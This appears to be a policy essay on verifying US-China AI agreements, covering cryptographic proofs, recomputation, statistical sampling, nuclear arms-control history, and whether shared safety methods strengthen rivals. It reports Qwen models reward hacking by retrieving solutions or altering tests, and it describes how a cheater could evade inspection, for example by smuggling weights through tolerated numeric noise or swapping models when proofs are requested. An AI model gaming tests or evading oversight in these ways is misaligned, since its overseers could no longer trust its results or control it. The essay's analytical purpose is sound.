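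Sable has two other drawbacks. Each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights, so Sable suits only open-weight models. Sable also proves statements about a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version's preferred next token matched the original's 86.3 percent of the time. A company would have to give its customers the whole-number version for the proof to apply to the model they use.

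FlashProve shows that it is possible to hide a large model's weights, although Anthropic demonstrated this on one of Meta's open-weight models. Wang designed a similar system for DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters.

### Repeating the calculation

Inspectors could instead rerun the calculation and compare the answers, which takes much less computing. Their computer would need the model's weights, so if the model is closed, the computer would have to sit inside an enclave or a neutral facility.

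Repeating a calculation often gives a slightly different result because computers round. If a computer keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. AI chips add numbers in different orders depending on the software and on how many requests they handle at once.

One response is to allow for small differences and use statistics. *DiFR* (2025) reports that 5,000 to 10,000 tokens are enough to reliably detect a provider that isn't running the model as it claims. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that checks only a sample of the calculation, which cuts proof time from minutes to milliseconds. Both methods give weaker assurance than a full proof.

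But a determined cheat can hide messages in the small differences that inspectors tolerate. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) estimates that about 0.1 bits per token can still be hidden this way. At that rate, a cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens per second, could smuggle out 40 megabits per second, enough to steal a one-terabyte model in under three days.

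*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) therefore aims for an exact match. Cankaya, who also wrote *A system overview*, found that common software gives identical results if the model, chip type, software versions and number of simultaneous requests stay the same. Only a few outdated routines behaved randomly. The developer has to record these settings, but only the number of requests changes from moment to moment, so keeping records adds negligible overhead.

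Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, so inspectors don't need the same chips as the developer. The largest complete demonstration used Qwen3 4B, a small model. Cankaya hasn't tuned the program for speed, and chips from other makers would need their own versions.

### What chip records can show about training

None of this would reveal a stronger model that the company trained and never mentioned. To find one, inspectors would have to account for how the company used its chips. The company would record what each chip was doing, save copies of a model at intervals during training, and give the inspectors only the hashes. The inspectors could then pick a random stretch of training between two saved copies, have a trusted computer repeat it, and check whether the resulting weights have the right hash.

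The inspectors would also compare the declared computation with what the chips could have done. An Nvidia H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second, and in practice might reach 40 percent of that. A data centre with 10,000 of them could therefore do about 10^25 operations in a month. If the owner declared a training run of 5 × 10^24 operations, the inspectors would ask what the chips did for the other half of the month. Power meters could show whether they were idle.

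The inspectors would have to trust the sensors, the guards and the count of chips. So far, this kind of monitoring exists only in small pilots. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that records network traffic and repeats calculations on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips, according to its paper *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Lucid Computing, a start-up, runs a test site with H100 chips, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the monitoring and publishes what it finds. Neither project has measured the cost of monitoring a whole data centre.

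Zero-knowledge proofs of training are at an earlier stage. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) estimates times for models with up to 13 billion parameters by adding up the times of individual operations on made-up data. It doesn't prove a complete training run.

Baker and colleagues list six ways to verify an agreement. Three rely on technology: security features in the chips, recorders on the network, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people, through whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and spying. Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done, while whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. However, a Chinese engineer who reported a violation to American inspectors would take an enormous risk, and an American engineer might face prosecution too.

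### How many checks are enough?

Inspectors don't need to examine everything. Suppose an agreement covers 1,000 workloads, meaning separate jobs such as training runs or batches of customer requests, and 50 of them (5 percent) break the rules. If the inspectors pick one at random, the chance that it is clean is 0.95. If they pick 60, the chance that all of them are clean is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times, or about 4.6 percent. They therefore have a chance of about 95 percent of catching at least one violation. In general, if a fraction *f* of workloads breaks the rules and inspectors examine *k* of them, the chance is:

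1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*

The number of checks inspectors need depends heavily on the fraction of workloads that are violations and hardly at all on the total number of workloads. Sixty checks would do almost as well among a billion workloads as among 1,000. To have the same chance of catching violations that make up 1 percent of the total, inspectors need about 300 checks, and for 0.1 percent they need about 3,000.

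This is why slow proofs can still be useful. *A system overview* gives the example of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day. With only 100 more chips, inspectors using zkLLM could check a random sample of about 11,000 of those requests. If all of them followed the rules, the inspectors could say with 95 percent confidence that no more than 0.028 percent of the day's requests had broken them. But 0.028 percent of 17 billion is nearly five million requests, enough for a cyberattack. Random checks can therefore show that cheating isn't widespread, but they are poor at ruling out a single dangerous use.

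The formula also assumes that the inspectors can choose from all the workloads, that the choice is random, and that they recognise a violation when they see one. The table shows how the 95 percent figure changes when these assumptions fail.

| Situation | Chance that 60 checks catch a violation |
|---|---|
| 50 of 1,000 workloads break the rules | 95% |
| The same, but a check recognises a violation only half the time | 78% |
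| The cheat moves 45 of the 50 to a hidden data centre | 27% |
| Only one of the 1,000 breaks the rules | 6% |
| The cheat moves all 50, or steers inspectors away from them | 0% |

Hidden data centres are the most serious problem, because checks at declared sites cannot find them. Satellites and spies can spot large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats 10,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, as a scale at which detection is possible, but acknowledges that this rests on a single analysis and that few people have studied deliberate concealment. At the rate above, that many chips would need only about 26 days to do as many operations as went into DeepSeek V4 Pro's main training, which is roughly estimated at 9 × 10^24.

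Sampling can fail in ways that are harder to notice. If the host knows which records the inspectors will ask for, it can keep evidence of violations out of those records. A company could also use the approved model whenever a customer asks for a proof and a different model the rest of the time. To prevent this, the company must commit to all its records before the inspectors choose which ones to check. The host may suspect that the inspectors are choosing records to learn its secrets, so the two sides can choose together. Each publishes the hash of a secret random number, then both reveal their numbers and use the sum to select the records, so neither side can control the selection.

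False alarms are another problem. If software faults give an honest workload a 1 percent chance of failing each check, an honest company has a 45 percent chance of failing at least one of 60 checks. A reader commenting on *A system overview* pointed out that a cheat could exploit this by staying within the usual level of noise until inspectors learned to ignore alarms. Exact matching helps inspectors determine which model ran, but it doesn't help much in judging what the model was used for.

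### Why neither side can simply bring its own box

Each side has reason to fear a device supplied by the other, since the inspector's could steal the host's secrets and the host's could report whatever the host wants. Buying the device from a third country helps only if each side believes that the other's spies haven't tampered with it.

Chips are especially hard to trust. *A system overview* cites researchers who built a hidden flaw into a chip by changing only the chemical treatment of some of its transistors. The change left the layout intact and was almost impossible to see even with an electron microscope. The paper also reports that nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades trying to make electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple circuits.

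If the two sides develop the tools together, each can look for the other's tricks before relying on the results. But each can also plant a hidden weakness, such as a way for the host to fake compliance or for the inspector to obtain the host's weights. The side that planted it would have little reason to use it early, so a tool could pass years of trials in which nobody cheated and still fail when an important claim was being checked.

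Bucknall and colleagues' remedy is to publish designs and reward people for finding flaws, which suits software well. Solberg has published Sable's code, for instance, so engineers in Beijing can read it, attack it or write their own program to check its proofs. The remedy works less well for hardware, because a published design doesn't show that the actual chip follows it. Baker and colleagues list checking a finished chip against its design as an unsolved problem. The two sides can partly address this by each building their own version from the same public design and comparing the outputs, as in the facility with three clusters. A cheat would then have to corrupt several independently made devices in the same way.

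Open designs also depend on both sides knowing about the same weaknesses in the underlying mathematics. This has been harder to assume since 5 December, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced cryptographic weaknesses without naming the algorithms. The weaknesses may not affect the hash functions behind commitments and proofs, but a Chinese expert can't be sure, and would be foolish to accept an American choice of algorithm until the details are public.

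### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar dispute over nuclear tests. In 1974 they had agreed to keep underground explosions below 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified the treaty, and American officials suspected that some Soviet tests were over the limit. The two sides also disagreed about how to measure an explosion. The Americans wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and calculate the size of the blast from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred to measure ground shaking from far away, which didn't require foreigners at the test site.

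They settled the matter by trying both. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Each host also measured its own explosion so that the two sides could compare results.

Each side let dozens of the other's specialists work for weeks at one of its most secret sites, described the rock around the explosion, and disclosed the size of five earlier tests so that the other could calibrate its seismometers. Neither disclosed how its bombs worked. The cable could have picked up electrical signals from the weapon that revealed its design, so the rules the two governments later agreed on let the host install equipment to block them.

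In June 1990, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev signed a new verification protocol that allowed both methods for larger tests. The treaty took effect that December, 16 years after it was signed. By then the Soviet Union had already carried out its last nuclear test, so the experiment did more to build confidence between the two governments than to detect violations.

It is still a good model for AI in one respect, because the two countries tested the instruments before they had to rely on them, on explosions that each let the other measure. But they already had a treaty that set a numerical limit, whereas the United States and China have not agreed on any limit for AI. The instruments also measured a physical event that the host could not secretly replace with another, while a company can swap one model for another in minutes.

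*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) concludes that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying AI development would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors overcame. The preparation includes developing ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and setting up an incomplete system early so that governments can fill the gaps when they want to. This conclusion seems right for declared data centres but is less reassuring for hidden ones, because seismometers thousands of kilometres away can detect a nuclear test but not a training run.

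### Have Americans and Chinese built anything together?

No American and Chinese teams are publicly known to have built or tested an AI verification tool together. Amodo and Lucid name no Chinese partner in their pilots. The closest thing to a joint effort is *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 24 November 2026), in which Chinese and Western authors discuss how the two countries could turn broad safety goals into checkable claims and how they might develop tools that both trust. They say that practical arrangements will need more research and testing, and the involvement of officials and industry.

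Researchers have nevertheless been using each other's work. Wang, at Zhejiang University, built on an American-designed proof system, and Solberg and Cankaya both demonstrated their methods on Alibaba's Qwen models. DeepSeek has published software for its V4 models that gives the same result however many requests the chips are handling, which removes one of the main obstacles to exact checking. DeepSeek presumably did this for its own reasons, such as making training more stable, but it would also help an inspector.

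A modern version of the 1988 experiment could start with open-weight models, so that neither side risked any secrets. An American team would run a public model and publish 1,000 claims about what it had done, 50 of them deliberately false. A Chinese team would choose 60 at random and try to catch a false one with its own tools. Then the teams would swap roles. They could go on to attack each other's devices, trying first to fake a pass and then to extract a file that the host had hidden as a stand-in for secret weights.

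## Could safety cooperation strengthen a rival?

Safety cooperation could strengthen a rival even if neither side shares model weights, because a method for making models behave better is valuable in itself. If the method also makes models more useful, an American laboratory that shares it may help a Chinese one catch up, and China's military may benefit too. Bucknall and colleagues list this among four risks of joint research. It is the most serious objection to cooperation because it applies even when everyone involved is sincere.

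### When a safety method is also an upgrade

The usual example is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which safety researchers helped develop to make AI systems do what people want. People compare a model's answers and pick the better ones. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer then trains the original model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

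OpenAI applied this method to its model GPT-3 in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The models trained this way also made up facts less often, but they were only slightly less toxic and no less biased. Later that year OpenAI used much the same method to build ChatGPT, so a technique with roots in safety research helped turn an awkward text predictor into a mass-market product.

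A better-measured example, from China in June 2026, concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns rewards in training by cheating. Developers reward coding models when their programs pass a set of tests, but a model can also pass through tricks such as finding the published solution or altering the tests, and training then reinforces the cheating. Researchers worry that a model that learns to cheat in training will also cheat when more is at stake. Alibaba's Qwen team found that one of its models passed 60 percent of its training attempts overall, but 72 percent of those in which it retrieved a ready-made solution.

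*The Verification Horizon* (2026) describes adding an AI judge to filter out badly designed tasks and a monitor to watch each step the model took. It reports that the share of benchmark problems the model solved by cheating then fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, while the share it solved honestly rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent.

OpenAI reported a similar double benefit for GPT-5. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training that scores each answer from 0 to 1 for helpfulness and for safety, then multiplies the two scores. A helpful but dangerous answer scores 0.9 × 0 = 0, while a safe answer that leaves out the dangerous details might score 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. In a controlled comparison with a model trained to refuse, the model trained this way gave safer answers to ambiguous questions about subjects such as biology, and its safe answers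 were more helpful.

Other safety methods make models worse at ordinary tasks, an effect researchers call the *safety tax*. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that RLHF can weaken translation and reading comprehension. Newer methods reduce the tax. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025) reports losses of under 1 percent on most tests of general ability, and 2.67 percent at worst. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), adding synthetic text to a model's training data improved its behaviour with only a marginal effect on its general abilities.

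A safety method that makes a model less capable or more expensive gives a rival no competitive advantage, but a company under pressure may not use it. Companies will quickly adopt a method that improves their products, but sharing it can also strengthen a rival. The safety benefit of sharing a method therefore tends to rise with the strategic risk.

### The RAND and Carnegie arguments

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) argues for caution. RLHF can teach a model Communist Party ideology as easily as American values. Developers can train a model to carry out cyberattacks using the same test that measures whether it can. Research into how models work internally is done mainly to make them safer, but in a few cases it has inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

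RAND also worries that making systems safer by sharing "seatbelts and brakes" could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". An army is unlikely to give an unreliable system control over anything important, but if the system becomes somewhat more reliable, the army may start using it where its remaining failures could spark a crisis.

One reply is that Chinese researchers will find most of these methods anyway. RAND accepts some truth in this, but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. If so, it could matter just as much that Chinese laboratories spend those months running powerful systems without a safeguard that Americans already have.

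Evidence since then suggests that withholding this kind of method achieves little. For its monitor, the Qwen team cited a publicly available 2025 paper by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. According to *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), the developers of another Chinese model noticed reward hacking in early experiments and took their own measures against it, adding training examples that improved the model's behaviour and deleting stored files that might contain solutions. This doesn't show that unpublished methods, the only ones a government could still withhold, would spread as fast.

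RAND concludes that it is safer to avoid technical cooperation and instead discuss subjects such as risk management and incident reporting. The United States might learn more than it teaches, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of incident reporting. RAND also thinks it is worth getting to know Chinese experts now, in case the two countries need to cooperate more closely later.

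Sheehan, at the Carnegie Endowment, is more willing to share technical methods. He argues that if a method made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. He accepts that testing for a dangerous ability can be close to building it. He also doubts that the United States will always lead in safety research, and argues that it would benefit from Chinese discoveries if it did not.

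His argument is persuasive for a method with those effects, but he doesn't name one. There is no general scale for measuring whether a model is 25 percent safer, and the effect on capability may become clear only after others have built on the method. The Qwen result is far from his ratio, because honest problem-solving rose by half. If an American laboratory had found the method first, it would have faced a much harder decision.

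### How much extra use cancels the benefit?

A simple formula captures the worry about brakes. Suppose a method cuts the average harm per use of a model by a fraction *s*, and the improved model attracts more use, by a fraction *d*. Total harm is the harm per use multiplied by the number of uses, so it falls only if:

(1 − *s*)(1 + *d*) < 1

If a safety method cuts harmful incidents per use by 25 percent, total incidents fall only if use grows by less than a third. Suppose a model causes 100 harmful incidents in a million uses. The method cuts that to 75 per million, but if people then use the model 1.33 million times, there are about 100 incidents again.

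| Cut in harm per use | Growth in use that cancels it |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 25% | 33% |
| 50% | 100% |
| 90% | 900% |

Sheehan's imaginary method passes easily if use grows only as much as capability, by 2 percent. Total harm would then be 0.75 × 1.02 = 0.765 of what it was, a fall of 23.5 percent. But a small improvement can cause a large jump in use if it makes a product good enough to rely on. RLHF would probably fail the test, because ChatGPT, which was trained with it, took language models from a small number of specialists to hundreds of millions of people. The formula doesn't count the benefits of use, though, and few people would call that result bad overall.

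It also assumes that new uses are no more dangerous than old ones, which RAND doubts. Suppose use grows by only 10 percent, but the new uses are in power stations and weapons, where each carries four times the usual harm. Total harm is then 0.75 × (1 + 0.1 × 4) = 1.05, a rise of 5 percent. An average also hides the fact that a single catastrophe could outweigh many small improvements.

The most important omission is military advantage. If better training helps a Chinese drone find American ships, the formula does not count this as harm, because the drone has done what its owners wanted. American officials could consider that the worst outcome. A low value of (1 − *s*)(1 + *d*) is therefore a good argument for sharing a way to stop chatbots from explaining how to make pathogens, but it is little help in deciding whether to share a way to make autonomous systems more dependable in general.

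### Locks on nuclear weapons

The United States faced a similar choice over permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons, and it gave the locks' basic design to the Soviet Union. In 1960, Harold Agnew, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, joined a congressional inspection of American nuclear weapons in Europe. He saw bombs on allied aircraft guarded by little more than a lone American sentry, and pressed for a lock. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

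Sharing the idea reduced the danger of an unauthorised Soviet launch, with little risk of strengthening the Soviet military. The Soviet Union already had nuclear weapons ready to fire, and a lock would not make them more powerful.

In the early 1980s Agnew, who had by then left Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site and brought back a request for help with the locks. Hecker (2026) writes in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* that this time the Energy Department refused, saying that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow such help. This seems a weak reason, since the treaty recognises China as a nuclear power and is mainly meant to stop other countries from getting the bomb. By 1994, Hecker and his colleagues at Los Alamos suspected that China had got help from Russia instead.

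The United States was also reluctant to share the locks with Pakistan. RAND reports that American policymakers feared Pakistan would keep its weapons at higher readiness if it had more control over them, increasing the overall risk. Pakistani officials worried that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling the weapon.

The Soviet case supports sharing a safeguard for a technology the rival already uses widely, while the Pakistani case supports caution if the safeguard would encourage the rival to use the technology more. Chinese companies already offer chatbots to hundreds of millions of people, so sharing a better way to keep those chatbots from helping terrorists is like sharing a lock for a missile that is already on alert. Sharing a method that makes a military system reliable enough to deploy is closer to the Pakistani case. Many AI safety methods would both prevent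 chatbot misuse and make military systems reliable enough to deploy.

### The nuclear laboratory exchanges of the 1990s

American and Chinese nuclear weapons scientists started visiting each other's laboratories after 1978. Yang Fujia, a physicist at Fudan University with close ties to the Chinese weapons programme, arranged many of the visits. In 1994 Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, persuaded the Energy Department to support a formal programme. He wanted to begin with basic science and build enough trust to discuss the safety of the weapons themselves. From what the Americans had learned, Chinese warheads seemed to rely on careful handling rather than on a design that would prevent a nuclear explosion in an accident.

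The State Department restricted the programme to preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and protecting nuclear materials, and officials from six agencies supervised it. Workshops began in 1996 and joint projects in 1997. In June 1998, the two sides spent a week in Beijing showing Chinese officials how to combine several technologies into one system for guarding nuclear material.

In 1995 a Chinese informant gave the CIA evidence that China had details of the W88, a modern American submarine warhead. A congressional committee chaired by Christopher Cox investigated, and its public report of May 1999 accused China of stealing warhead designs. *The Cox Report and the US-China Arms Control Technical Exchange Program* (Di Capua, 1999) quotes the committee's allegation that the exchanges helped China target American weapons scientists. Di Capua, who worked at one of the laboratories, replied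 that everyone involved had recognised this risk from the beginning and acted to limit it, and that the committee had ignored those precautions. China's foreign ministry said the country had "never stolen any nuclear secrets", as quoted by the Arms Control Association.

A government panel led by Admiral David Jeremiah was more cautious. It found that China had obtained classified warhead information by espionage, and that this had probably sped up parts of its weapons programme. But it judged that China had more likely used the information to guide its own designs than to copy American ones. The panel also urged the government to assess the laboratory contacts separately, because they could be valuable for safety.

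No public evidence shows that the W88 secrets leaked through the exchange programme. The document the informant supplied was dated 1988, six years before the programme was approved, though less formal visits had been going on for a decade by then. The FBI's main suspect, the Los Alamos scientist Wen Ho Lee, pleaded guilty to mishandling secret data, and prosecutors never charged him with spying.

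China broke off contact with the American laboratories after the Cox report, and American officials discouraged resuming it. When Hecker tried to restart the programme in 2004, a Chinese general asked for a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. The Bush administration was willing to call it legal but not beneficial. The two countries still worked together through China's civilian nuclear institute, and before the 2008 Beijing Olympics they improved security at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. The American and Chinese weapons laboratories never resumed their programme, though the Chinese laboratories continued to work with Russia's.

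Both sides had learned something of military value. Yanliang Pan reports in the Foreign Service Journal (2026) that what American visitors learned about China's test tunnels later helped the United States estimate the power of Chinese nuclear weapons more precisely. Hecker thinks China was more interested in how Americans did research than in specific secrets, and it later rebuilt its weapons laboratory along American lines. He gives much of the credit to published work and to Chinese scientists returning from the West, but his account should still worry supporters of AI exchanges, because visitors can learn how a good laboratory works without seeing any secret files.

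The exchanges also show how little friendly scientists may reveal about their government's plans. In October 1994, while Hecker's team was visiting China's main weapons laboratory, China tested a nuclear device as part of its work on more advanced warheads. Hecker did not know about the test at the time.

On balance, this history supports cooperation on narrow subjects such as guarding dangerous material, where the benefits lasted and both countries wanted the same result. It gives much less support to Hecker's broader plan, which nobody tried. It also shows that such work is vulnerable to scandals elsewhere. The Cox committee complained that the government had never made a definite assessment of the risks and benefits, and without one, supporters had trouble defending the programme. Hecker and Di Capua worked for the laboratories and had reason to defend the programme, so an independent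 assessment at the time would have been more convincing than their accounts.

### Spying, bargaining and unequal openness

Some Americans, including the former export control official whom Chow quotes, see intelligence gathering as a reason to hold talks. China can use the talks to gather intelligence too. Which country gains more depends on the subject. Americans can already study China's published models, so they have most to learn about its unreleased models and military plans, which Chinese participants are least likely to discuss. Chinese engineers could learn a lot from a detailed conversation with someone who works on closed American models. That risk is a good reason to base technical meetings on published methods and public models, and to keep visitors out of the leading laboratories.

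Another fear is that China will offer safety measures in return for chips. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if chips are all China wants, because AI safety is a hard problem that keeps changing, and a government that works on it only as a favour to another country will do it badly. This argument applies more to testing and research, which take years of effort, than to a simple commitment such as staffing a hotline, which a government could keep for purely selfish reasons.

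Critics also say that the exchange would be unequal because American safety research is more advanced and the United States is the more open society. But in AI, each side is open about different things. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, and the Qwen team gave its American competitors a tested method for reducing cheating. The United States was also the less open side in part of the nuclear exchanges. After Americans had visited China's test site, the Energy Department refused Chinese scientists' request to see the one in Nevada. Insisting on identical access would rule out most useful exchanges, but each side could reasonably expect something of similar value in return.

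### Why China suspects American motives

Chinese officials object that the United States may use safety as an excuse to hold China back. China had a similar suspicion about the 1963 test ban treaty between the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. Pan recounts that China, which tested its first bomb the following year, called the treaty "a big fraud" meant to preserve the three countries' nuclear monopoly. The treaty did reduce radioactive fallout, but it was much easier to accept for countries that already had the bomb and could keep testing underground.

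The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 essay by a critic of American export controls, argues that something similar has happened in AI. AI safety researchers popularised the idea of controlling dangerous AI by controlling the computing power needed to build it. They first worried about misuse by anyone, but by 2022 the policy was to restrict China's access to advanced chips. The essay also notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in 2017 that a US–China race could lead to safety catastrophes, and later called for limits on rivals' access to chips. The essay gives too little weight to the military reasons for the controls. But a Chinese official who hears Anthropic call for both AI safety and chip controls could understandably conclude that the two are linked.

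Americans are suspicious too. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, describes China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a "parallel-institution play" to challenge the British and American AI safety institutes. Each side can therefore dismiss the other's safety proposals as bids for advantage, and may sometimes be right.

These suspicions could make AI more dangerous. *America First Meets Safety First* (Brundage and Werner, 2025) argues that if China's leaders come to see American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they may cut corners on safety to catch up. It recommends that the United States assure Beijing that it doesn't intend to use AI to undermine the party's authority. Such an assurance would be easy to give, but Beijing would have trouble believing it while American officials talk of winning the race and tighten controls on chips.

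China's record on nuclear testing suggests which AI agreements it might accept. In 1994 a senior Chinese weapons scientist told Hecker that China would sign a complete ban on tests, but only after carrying out a few more. China finished its tests in July 1996 and signed the treaty that September. If it treats AI the same way, it will resist limits on development as long as it thinks they would keep it in second place. It has much less reason to resist a shared definition of an AI incident or a common test of whether models can help someone make biological weapons, because neither would stop it from catching up.
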